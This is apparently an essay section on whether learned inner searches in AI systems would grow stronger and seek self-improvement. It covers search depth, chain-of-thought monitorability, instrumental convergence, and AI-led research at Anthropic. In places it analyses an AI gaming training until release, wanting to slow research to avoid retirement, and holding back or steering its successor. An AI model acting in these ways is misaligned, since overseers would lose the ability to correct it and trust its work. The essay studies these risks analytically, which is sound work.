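A search could accept any goal and still be weak. Step 4 of the argument is that an inner search gets stronger as it gets more computation. This requires a network that can supply the computation and a search that can use it.

More steps let a search look further ahead. More memory lets it hold more options at once and avoid repeating work. In a town laid out as a grid of 10 by 10 blocks, there are 184,756 routes from one corner to the opposite one that never turn back, but only 121 crossings. A search that remembers the best way to reach each crossing can solve 121 small problems instead of comparing every route. On a 20-by-20 grid, there are about 138 billion routes and 441 crossings.

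Many problems have more crossings. A search on those problems mainly needs better guidance about where to look, which extra computation doesn't automatically provide.

### What fits in one forward pass

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same number of steps in sequence however hard the question is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that, in a single pass, such a network can solve only problems that suit shallow circuits, which can get wider, but not deeper, as the input gets longer. It therefore probably can't solve problems in which each step needs the result of the one before.

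Repeated squaring is an example. Starting from 3, each step squares the number and keeps the remainder after dividing by 77, which gives 9, 4, 16 and 25. If the divisor is very large and its factors are unknown, nobody knows how to get the thousandth result without working through the earlier ones.

A forward pass can still do a lot in parallel. The small transformers that learned to search graphs worked on every vertex at once, so their range could double with each layer. But a parallel search needs room for all its options. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Leela's network has 1,024 numbers for each of 64 squares at every layer, or 65,536 in total. With about 30 legal moves in each position, there are about 27,000 possible lines of three moves and 810,000 of four. Even at one number per line, the network couldn't hold all the four-move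 lines at once. Yet it plays at grandmaster level in a single pass, so any look-ahead it does must be very selective.

The errors of language models in the star-graph experiments also suggest that the models had too few steps. Xu and colleagues gave longer branches to models that had learned to trace a branch back from the goal. Most of the wrong answers were points on the correct branch, so the models had apparently started in the right place and run out of steps before they reached the centre.

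Making a network bigger doesn't help much with this. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how many basic operations a system can do in sequence without passing through readable text. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, $w$ numbers per token (a token is a word or part of one) and an input of $n$ tokens, it is roughly

$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 w \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17\big).$$

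A hypothetical network with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and an input of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × 86, or 5,160. Doubling its width raises the depth to 5,400, an increase of less than 5%. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, but the depth of open models has hardly grown in recent years.

Developers have instead let models write out their working, with each token becoming part of the model's next input. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of working gets 1,000 further passes, each able to build on the earlier ones. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model can, for example, keep track of a changing state through a long sequence. If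 the number can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a manageable problem.

Recurrence lifts the limit without written reasoning. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same layers many times before it outputs anything, so ten loops through the invented network would give a depth of 51,600. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that written reasoning can, in the same number of steps. All these theorems are about what the weights could represent, and they leave open whether training would find such weights.

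### Thirty options per step

Suppose that a search has $b$ options at each step and examines every sequence of $d$ steps. There are $b^d$ sequences, so a search that can afford to examine $N$ of them reaches a depth of

$$d = \frac{\log N}{\log b}.$$

Doubling $N$ adds $\log 2 / \log b$ to the depth. With 30 options, that is about 0.2 of a step, and searching one step deeper takes 30 times as much computation.

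| Increase in computation | Steps gained with 30 options | Steps gained with 3 options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 1,000,000 times | 4.1 | 12.6 |

The right-hand column shows the effect of guidance. A search that can examine 810,000 sequences reaches four steps ahead if it covers all 30 options at each step. If good heuristics narrow the options to three, it reaches about twelve. A full search would need 656 billion times as much computation to reach that far. Most large gains must therefore come from better heuristics, and in a trained network, training puts those in the weights. The difficulty resembles the rising-cost case of the toy model of task variety, but here each extra bit of search doubles the computation needed to run it.

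Even pruning methods that never cause errors rely on guidance about which options to examine first. Chess engines commonly use alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative. This roughly doubles the depth the engine can reach if it always examines the best moves first, but saves nothing if it examines the worst moves first.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) incidentally measured how much better a chess engine plays when it can concentrate its search on promising moves. One version of Stockfish searched each legal move for 50 milliseconds, or about 1.5 seconds per position. Another had 1.5 seconds per position to divide among the moves as its search progressed. The first reached an Elo rating of 2,711 in their tournament and the second reached 2,935, a gap that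 would give the second about 78% of the points in a match between them.

The branching calculation is too pessimistic for problems that split into parts. Eight steps with 30 options each make 656 billion sequences. A planner that already has the correct halfway point can run two four-step searches instead, which cover 1.62 million sequences in total, but the halfway point is another kind of guidance. In a competitive game, even an extra fifth of a step of depth may also be enough of an advantage to beat the opponent.

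### Training or searching: Hex and chess

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training could replace search in Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks using the AlphaZero method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Hand-written code then ran a tree search guided by each network. On the largest board, ten times as much training computation replaced about fifteen times as much search, down to a search of a single position. If the rate held exactly, a player that trained with 100 times as much computation and examined one position would be as strong as a player that examined 225.

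Jones had expected search during play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that the two traded so evenly. On reflection, Jones explained that a search only has to optimise for the position on the board, whereas training has to optimise for every position that might arise. The same comparison favoured an inner search in the toy model. In Hex, however, training compared well because the computation it uses is spread over every later game.

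When Jones kept a network fixed and enlarged its search tree, the network's strength followed an S-shaped curve, rising substantially and then levelling off. The same heuristics could therefore benefit from only a limited amount of search.

Across the networks, a player with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Jones noticed that the same result comes from a very simple contest in which each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. A player with two draws against one draws the highest number two-thirds of the time, and a player with ten times as much computation still loses one game in eleven. Jones had also wondered whether performance would jump at some level of computation, as it might if a network suddenly learned a key idea, but it improved smoothly. Hex has very simple rules, though, so other tasks could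 differ.

Ruoss and colleagues compared how chess networks played on their own and when guiding a tree search of 400 simulated lines of play.

| Network | Choosing moves alone | Guiding 400 simulations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |

These gains are large, roughly 65 to 80 rating points for each doubling of the search. But without search, Leela's network was 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, so switching to the better network added almost as much strength as 400 simulations.

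Ruoss and colleagues also trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's judgements of 15 billion moves. Its tournament rating was 2,299, and its rating in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which uses a different scale, was 2,895. Outside code used the model to score every legal move and then played the best one, which is a limited form of search. The system still played at grandmaster level without examining any later positions. It never fully matched Stockfish, and the researchers suspected that closing the gap might take a better design rather than a larger network.

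### Whether a search can supply its own heuristics

*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* expects the first real optimiser in a network to be so much better than its competitors that it soon has spare capacity. The branching calculation makes this harder to believe. If a small search came to use ten times as much of the network's computation, it would search less than one step further ahead in a problem with 30 options at each step. To do much better, it would need better heuristics, which are stored in weights that only training changes. The search might still improve well beyond its starting point, but only as fast as training changes those weights.

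AlphaZero is the best reply to this, because its search produced the heuristics that made further search worthwhile. Its tree search improves on the moves the network first suggests, the network trains on games played with the improved moves, and the better network then guides a better search. Jones describes this process taking a network from random to superhuman play with no human input.

Suppose, as an idealised example, that each round of training teaches the network to match the evaluation of a full two-step search without searching. Each round then adds two steps of foresight and takes only 900 evaluations per position, whereas extending a single full search would multiply the number of evaluations by 900 for each further two steps. Real networks don't learn to reproduce a search perfectly, as the gap between Stockfish and its imitator shows, so each round loses some of the benefit.

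The weakness of the reply is that programmers wrote AlphaZero's tree search and arranged for the network to train on the results, whereas an inner search has no such arrangement. What it discovers during a forward pass is lost unless it affects the output and training reinforces that output. Reinforcement learning can do this, because it strengthens whatever in the network led to a rewarded action. But it may strengthen a heuristic that gives the same answer directly, making the search less necessary. More training replaced search in Hex, and could do the same inside a network.

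A search can also improve its guidance while it runs, for example with Wentworth's method of relaxing a problem's constraints. Such methods need time and memory before they help, so they would benefit a system that runs for hours far more than a search that has to finish within one forward pass.

### Search in written steps

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long working before they answer. A model may try one approach, notice a mistake and go back to try another. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares this to jotting down the working for a hard maths problem. The working gives the model memory and extra steps, and training guides what it tries.

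*Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), from Microsoft Research, tested nine leading models on tasks that could benefit from step-by-step work, including mathematics, calendar planning and navigation. Some were NP-hard problems, for which every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. Written reasoning gives a model far more room to deal with the branching possibilities in a problem, though it doesn't eliminate them.

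In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on questions from 43 sets of tests. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on questions that take people roughly three minutes. That task length has doubled about every 373 days, compared with every 182 days in an earlier study of software tasks where models could write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues conclude that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning rather than from more reasoning within a forward pass.

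That is probably right, but the comparison is rough. The two studies used different tasks, and the 95% interval for the slower trend runs from 167 to 691 days, which includes the faster trend. Some of the questions tested factual recall. Three minutes is a lower bound, because reasoning models may do unusually badly when forced to answer at once.

Reasoning models support part of step 4, since training has produced systems that search and do better with more time. On a generous reading they are mesa-optimisers, because the trained weights determine what to try next and when to stop. But the original argument concerned a search that arises inside a network without anyone intending it. With reasoning models, developers provide the space for working, reward good results and pay for the extra computation. These models therefore mostly change the argument's subject, and the pressing problem becomes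 what a deliberately trained search optimises for and how much of the search people can read.

People can read only part of a model's reasoning, and that part may be shrinking. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes improved reasoning without written steps. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. Both are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale.

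Hidden loops could speed this up. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique that improved OpenAI's Astra model would also make it reveal less of its thinking. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, described reports that the technique was "recurrent depth", which means looping. He also quoted OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company was committed to keeping its models' written reasoning interpretable. Redwood Research considers Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. It calls the cause unclear, although the public evidence is consistent with greater depth.

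If leading models do use loops, step 4 becomes relevant again in roughly its original form, because developers could give an unwritten search more steps without retraining the network. There is already some evidence that a learned search can use extra steps. The Sokoban agent formed better plans when researchers made it wait, and a recurrent network trained on paths of up to five edges could follow paths of eight. Both networks were small, and each handled only one kind of task.

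### What time horizons measure

The best-known evidence of rapid progress comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

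This is strong evidence that whole systems are quickly becoming more capable, but much weaker evidence about why. METR tests a model together with a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop of acting, seeing the result and acting again. A long task might involve finding one fault in a program, fixing it, running the program and discovering another. A model could get better at this by knowing more about programming, writing out its reasoning better, using its tools more skilfully or noticing its mistakes sooner. Any of these would lengthen the horizon even if the amount of search inside each forward pass stayed the same.

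A two-hour horizon measures how long a person would need for a task, not how long the system searches. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR attributes much of this to agents taking fewer actions, since they can often write code in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly. Working this way looks more like the result of better heuristics than of a longer search.

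The pattern of progress also suggests that the gains come from training rather than from a general inner search. Newsroom America attributes gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. Models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. This gap may not last, because models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. But if a general inner search were driving the progress, one would expect its benefits to depend less on whether developers could check the answers.

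## Whether an inner optimiser would want to improve itself, and could

More computation may strengthen a search without giving the system that runs it a reason to seek more. The usual argument that it would have such a reason is about artificial agents in general. In a 2008 talk, Omohundro said that systems with goals would want to improve themselves and that trying to stop them was hopeless. He called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and pointed to a human self-improvement industry worth $8 billion.

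Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a more careful version of Omohundro's argument. Some means are useful for such a wide range of goals that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and his examples include self-preservation and cognitive enhancement. An agent that reasons better makes better decisions, so it is more likely to get what it wants, even if it only wants to count the grains of sand on a beach. Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives", but Bostrom finds the word misleading, because people can have good reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

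### What the argument needs

For an inner optimiser to have a reason of this kind, four conditions have to hold:

- It has a goal about the world, so it scores its options by what they will bring about outside its own calculations.
- The goal reaches beyond the current output, because improvements take time to make and pay off later.
- It represents its own abilities as something that could be better, and knows of some action that might improve them.
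- It expects to gain more from the improvement than the improvement costs.

Short versions of the argument tend to omit the last condition, but Bostrom includes it. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and knowledge takes effort to acquire and space to store. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it needs less once it has settled.

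*Instrumental Convergence?* gives an example in which self-improvement wastes time. An agent's only goal is to bring somebody a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to enhance its cognition would delay the delivery.

Suppose that a job would take $W$ hours, and that an agent could first spend $h$ hours on an improvement that makes it work $s$ times as fast. It finishes sooner if

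$$h + \frac{W}{s} < W, \quad \text{which means} \quad W > \frac{hs}{s-1}.$$

An improvement that takes ten hours and doubles the agent's speed is worth making only for jobs that would otherwise take more than 20 hours. Fetching milk takes far less time than that. Calculating the digits of pi for ever has no limit on $W$, so any improvement of this sort eventually saves more time than it takes. Bostrom similarly expects enhancement to be very valuable to an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence.

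A modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour, however. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paper clips. After making them, it could use any extra resources to check and recheck that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the last, but if the agent has nothing better to do and loses nothing by using the resources, it has no reason to stop.

### A regression, a box pusher and a lasting goal

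The small transformers that fit a prediction rule to their input fail the first condition because they search only over settings of that rule, which don't include actions such as getting a faster chip, even if that would help.

Nothing about fitting a regression gives a text predictor a goal about its future predictions. A far more capable predictor would need such a goal to try to take over computers in order to predict better, as people sometimes imagine. The goal would have to concern future predictions because the next word is due at the end of the current forward pass, long before any new hardware could help. The predictor would also have to represent the outside world, compare actions there and find one it could carry out through its output.

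The Sokoban agent, which extends paths from boxes and targets across the board, comes closer. Its plans concern the future of the board and run to the end of the level. Its only actions are moves in four directions, but it can still improve its thinking by getting more time.

### Pacing to gain time

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every move lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected in 2024 that the extra moves gave its network time to finish a plan.

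They recorded 13,702 of these circles on medium-difficulty levels. Most began within the first five moves, when a single bad push can make a level impossible. On hard levels, they compared the agent's plans during circles with its plans at the same stage of other games. They scored the plans by F1, which combines how many of the predicted moves are right with how many of the actual moves are predicted. Plans averaged 51% at the start of a circle, compared with 68% in the other games. During circles, the score then rose by 0.96 points per step and the planned paths grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 0.60 points and 1.37 squares in the other games.

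Giving the agent time by making it stand still largely replaced the pacing. When the researchers did this for six turns at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they did it at the moment the agent would have started a circle, the agent then followed the same route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

They also trained new agents that could stand still at a lower penalty than moving. The lower this penalty was, the more the agents stood still. The total time they spent standing still or circling stayed roughly constant, though they solved somewhat fewer levels. A small share of the circles may have been accidental, but most of them clearly had a function, as a bottle cap does.

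The rewards explain why training would produce this behaviour. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and loses 0.1 points per move, so it loses 0.4 points by moving in a circle of four moves. Counting only the bonus for finishing, the circle increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points. The real threshold is lower, because an agent that doesn't finish keeps losing points until time runs out.

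Gradient descent could therefore strengthen any weights that happened to make the agent wander when its plan was incomplete. A rule such as "if no path is strong enough, step onto a free square" would be enough. The network would not need to represent that it thinks, or that thinking longer would help. Similarly, people's pupils widen in the dark, which improves their sight whether or not they want to see better.

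The pacing is therefore evidence of selection pressure, not of an instrumental incentive. Even in the experiment with a low penalty for standing still, the behaviour changed because the researchers trained new agents under new penalties. Researchers could test for an instrumental incentive by adding an unfamiliar square that gave the network ten extra runs per move. A system that wanted more computation, and could find out what the square did, would go there without further training. The Sokoban results give no evidence that this agent would do so.

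The benefit of waiting is also limited. Six extra steps at the start raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%, but the rate fell slightly with more than 16. Bush and colleagues confirmed that the agent they studied solved more levels when they gave it up to five extra steps.

### An optimiser with a lasting goal

A model's inner search might score plans by whether a certain website will still be running in ten years. Such a model would have a goal about the world that extends far beyond its current output. If its training data covered AI, it would have learned that some models are more capable than others. Greater capability would help it foresee faults and attacks, so it may have a reason to improve itself, unless it could get the same help more easily by calling an engineer.

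| Condition | Fits a regression | Plans box pushes | Pursues a lasting goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a goal about the world | No | Only about the board | Yes |
| The goal reaches beyond the current output | No | To the end of the level | Yes |
| Represents its own improvement as possible | No | No sign of it | Probably, if it knows about AI |
| Expects a gain greater than the cost | Does not arise | No sign that it makes the comparison | Depends on the goal and the alternatives |

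The networks that researchers have taken apart contain nothing like the third system. It is hard to say whether training would produce one, because different goals can earn the same rewards in training. Just as the maze agent might learn to pursue red things instead of doors, a model trained on month-long projects could learn the goal of finishing the present project or the goal of making such projects succeed for ever. Only the second goal would leave the model with a reason to become more capable after the project ended.

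### How strong a claim the critics reject

An agent might not pursue more capability even if it would help. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

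Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that the usual case for disaster depends on. An agent with several goals doesn't sacrifice all the others for whatever is most useful to one. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught.

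One of those arguments is a set of theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a much simplified version, an agent must choose between being shut down, which is a single outcome, and entering a room from which it can reach any of three other outcomes. In three-quarters of the possible rankings of the four outcomes, without ties, the best outcome is one of the three in the room, so most of the possible agents avoid being shut down.

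Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown outcome with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the room still has three, the best outcome is in Dreamland in 100 of every 103 cases. By the same counting, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland and stay there for ever. Rejecting this conclusion because the sheep states are all much alike means giving up the method of counting outcomes.

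Thorstad's deeper objection is that we learn little about the values an agent is likely to have by reshuffling its values. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. An agent with those two values swapped would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become such an agent.

*Instrumental Convergence?* applies decision theory to self-improvement more directly. It considers an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices the agent would be more likely than not to make. It finds a bias towards keeping options open and towards preserving the agent's present desires, but none towards cognitive enhancement. It also criticises the common remark that an AI "will be incentivised" to do something, because this may mean only that success would be useful to the AI, in the way that a billion dollars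 would be useful to most people even though they never try to make it.

The best reply to Thorstad is that step 5 doesn't need the strong claim. An inner optimiser could want to improve itself somewhat, as people do, without being willing to disempower anyone. Thorstad accepts that it would be unsurprising for artificial agents to seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense of being better placed to achieve one's goals, and becoming more capable is an obvious way to be better placed. So a moderate version of step 5 survives the criticism, but it doesn't imply that the agent would improve itself regardless of the consequences.

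The result about random desires has a different weakness, which is that training doesn't choose desires at random. Developers want models that finish long, difficult tasks, and such models seem more likely than a random agent to have goals that greater capability would help them achieve. But developers also train models to respect people's interests. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, and that they model agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

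Thorstad supports this with a conversation in which GPT-4o was asked to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. It refused to give everybody tumours for research, and explained why. This shows that a model can represent the objection, but it is weaker evidence that the objection would determine what the model did, particularly if an inner search were choosing the action. For example, Leela's chess network sometimes rates the result of the correct move higher than that of the move it plays.

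### Why an AI might prefer to stay as it is

If most agents have a reason to preserve their goals, that reason may count against improving themselves. Salib illustrates this with an AI trained to make paper clips. During training it has come to value bending metal into clips, because that earned the reward. It then trains a more capable successor on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient, and comes to value casting. The successor is much better at the original objective, but the first AI sees it as a disaster because it uses up metal that could have been bent.

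This problem is worse for a mesa-optimiser than for the hand-written systems considered in older arguments. A program with its goal written in one place can copy the goal into a new program. A mesa-optimiser could perhaps copy the base objective, but its own goal is different and may be spread over billions of weights. To pass its own goal on, it would first have to find the goal and understand how the weights represent it, which human researchers can barely do for a network trained to push boxes.

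Exact copies would at least start with the same goal. But if the goal refers to the AI itself, as in "bend as much metal as I can", every copy would compete with it for metal. Salib thinks such goals are likely, because training usually rewards a model for its own results. Faster hardware carries less risk, though an AI that tried to build it might need to do many things people would notice.

An AI will hold back for this reason only if it recognises the danger, and only until it learns how to give a successor its own goals. Salib therefore expects the order in which three abilities appear to matter a great deal:

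1. Recognising the danger is probably easiest. It requires only an understanding that a more capable system might want something else, which most people can grasp from a film.
2. Improving AI requires that understanding and a great deal of technical skill.
3. Aligning the improved AI is probably hardest, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build a capable one with a particular goal.

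If AIs can understand the danger before they can improve themselves, an AI that could improve itself would wait. In 2024, GPT-4 could already explain the danger but was not very good at machine-learning research. AI progress has continued since then, but this doesn't refute Salib, because he predicted a plateau only if AIs had a say, and so far people have made the decisions.

Many people still expect AIs to improve themselves. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, predicts that AIs that can do so probably will, since being smarter helps with almost anything. It suggests that an AI produced by gradient descent might work out how to build one that is much easier to understand. That would make the successor's goal easier to set, but the first AI would still need to know its own goal well enough to write it down.

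In *truepath's Shortform*, a LessWrong user asks how rapid self-improvement could be compatible with alignment being hard, since the AI would face the alignment problem too. A reader replied that an AI that wants paper clips has a strong reason to work out how to make its successors want them. This explains why the AI would try to solve the problem, but not how it could. *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* adds that an AI could experiment on copies of itself and inspect itself more deeply than people can. More importantly, it says that a successor's extra power might be worth the risk of losing some of the AI's goals.

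How much risk is worth taking depends on the AI's prospects if it stays as it is. Suppose that it has a probability $V$ of achieving its goal unaided, that a successor with the same goal would have a higher probability $V'$, and that with probability $d$ the successor wouldn't share the goal and would achieve none of it. Building the successor is worthwhile when

$$(1-d)V' > V, \quad \text{or} \quad d < 1 - \frac{V}{V'}.$$

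Suppose $V'$ is 90%. An AI that already has an 80% chance of success should then accept a risk of at most about 11%, while one with a 30% chance should accept up to about 67%. Both limits are lower if the successor might do harm by the first AI's standards, rather than just fail to help.

So an AI with a modest, nearly finished task has little reason to gamble, while a weak AI with an ambitious goal has a strong reason to. Salib observes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, and argues that this gives an AI another reason to want to slow human research down. But an AI that expects its developers to retire it soon has a low $V$, so it might accept a large risk with a successor of its own because it expects to achieve very little otherwise.

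There may also be many AIs. If 99 of them refuse to build a successor and one doesn't care what its successor wants, the careless one shapes the next generation. Salib thinks AIs might be able to agree on restraint, because the first ones able to improve themselves would be few and might be able to inspect each other's code. This is possible, but only if they can understand the code, and such an agreement wouldn't stop people from building better models.

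### Thinking longer

An agent that acts over several steps can often improve its results just by taking more steps. A reasoning model can reason for longer before it answers, much as the Sokoban agent delays its first push. This doesn't change the weights, so it avoids most of Salib's problem. It also needs no special access if the developers let the model decide how long to reason.

It is a weak form of self-improvement, though. A search with many options at each step needs far more time to look slightly further ahead, and the model is no better at the next problem unless it stores what it learned from the last one in notes, programs or the weights of a later model.

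### Influencing its own training

Training changes a network based on its behaviour, so a network that understood this could, in principle, affect its own training by choosing how to behave. In *Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, the inner circuit does roughly this by serving the training criterion until the product is released.

This seems a better way to protect a goal than to gain ability. Training is already making the network more capable, so the network need only perform well and let training continue. The network also doesn't control which changes training makes. If some part of the network makes its performance worse, training will tend to weaken that part. The network would need to understand training in detail to steer it towards a particular new ability.

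Protecting its goal may matter more to such a system anyway. Bostrom considers this in a sense more fundamental than survival for software agents, which are easy to copy or move. An agent that stops existing but leaves a successor with the same goal may have lost very little by its own standards.

### Rewriting weights, or everything around them

Early writers on self-improvement often imagined an AI that read its own source code, found the flaws and fixed them. This approach suits a program that people have written in separate parts. A programmer can replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one, test it by itself and leave the rest alone.

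A trained network has few such parts. Its knowledge and methods are mixed together in the same billions of weights, and one weight may affect many unrelated behaviours. An AI that tried to edit its own weights by hand would be competing with gradient descent, which already adjusts them well. It would also have trouble checking that an edit had left its goal intact. A future AI might learn to predict the effects of such edits, as AI has learned to predict how proteins fold, but it would probably need many experiments first.

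The usual reply is that weights are more like a compiled program than source code. The design of the network, the training algorithm and the data correspond to the source code, and all of them are in ordinary files that people and AI systems can read and change. Testing a new design, though, requires training a network with it. Small trials are cheap, but a full-sized one can be extremely expensive, so each round of improvement takes money and time as well as ideas. The new network may also have different goals.

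Some improvements avoid that risk. Faster arithmetic and better use of a chip's memory let the same weights run more efficiently, with little or no change in the model's behaviour. An AI could also extend its abilities with tools. Omohundro suggested in the 2008 talk that an AI unable to alter its own code might build a second layer on top of it and improve that instead. A language model with fixed weights can do something similar by writing programs, instructions and notes for later use. People, for example, are bad at solving large logic puzzles in their heads, but they have written programs that solve them quickly.

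Deep-learning systems probably still have plenty of room for improvement. In the comments on *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, an essay from 2021, one commenter claimed to have improved on three published deep-learning papers in a few months, because the researchers hadn't fully understood why their techniques worked. Another commenter spent days investigating a network's disappointing accuracy before finding a mistake in the code that multiplied its matrices. The mistake was hard to notice because training had partly compensated for it. A patient AI could find many faults like these without any deep new ideas.

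The essay itself predicts a more radical change, in which networks take over the design of their own architecture and learning algorithms and rearrange themselves as they run. People still designed the architecture and algorithms in 2021, but researchers had also once designed the features that a vision system looked for, until networks learned better ones. The predicted change would be the closest thing to a mesa-optimiser improving itself from the inside. One reader doubted that the designs would change so quickly or so much, because brains have kept a similar layout across many species.

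The essay contrasts this with an older picture from Yudkowsky, in which an AI reads research papers, discusses ideas with people and rewrites its own code. The essay dismisses all of that as unnecessary, but what AI companies describe in 2026 looks much more like Yudkowsky's picture.

### AI doing AI research

Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (17 September 2026) reported that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that the share was under 1% in February, and that "leading" means Claude did most of a piece of work from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

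Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks drawn from internal records and messages and sorted into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the work, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The exact percentage therefore depends on a Claude model's judgement of work done by Claude models. But small errors in the ratings can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

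The supervision was itself largely automatic. One system checked agents' actions before they took effect, and blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions in August. Another flagged around 100,000 records a week for closer examination, and about 50 of those reached a human reviewer.

Claude also seems to be getting better at deciding what to do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

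All this has sped research up less than one might expect. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If AI does a share $p$ of the work in no time at all, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes faster by a factor of

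$$\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

This is only 1.35 for $p = 26\%$, but 10 for 90% and 100 for 99%. The real process is messier, because AI also speeds up the work that people lead and some experiments take a fixed time to run. But the formula shows why a steady rise in AI's share could have a small effect for a long time and a very large one near the end. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in the most extreme scenario Anthropic describes, only the supply of computing power limits the pace.

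None of this is evidence that Claude wants to improve itself. People chose the projects, assigned the work and decided what to do with the results. A model with no goal beyond its current task could do the same research, just as the Sokoban agent can gain thinking time without wanting it.

The figures are much more relevant to step 6. For a long time, one could object that an inner optimiser would have no practical way to improve AI. Leading models now have the skills, and their developers give them the code, the computers and the task. If a model used for research did contain an optimiser with a lasting goal, the optimiser could work on its successor without having to escape. It would, however, face the problem that Salib describes, because the successor would have whatever goals the developers' training happened to produce. It might work hard on the successor's abilities, hold the research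 back, or try to influence the successor's goals. A rise in the share of research led by AI wouldn't show which of these it was doing.
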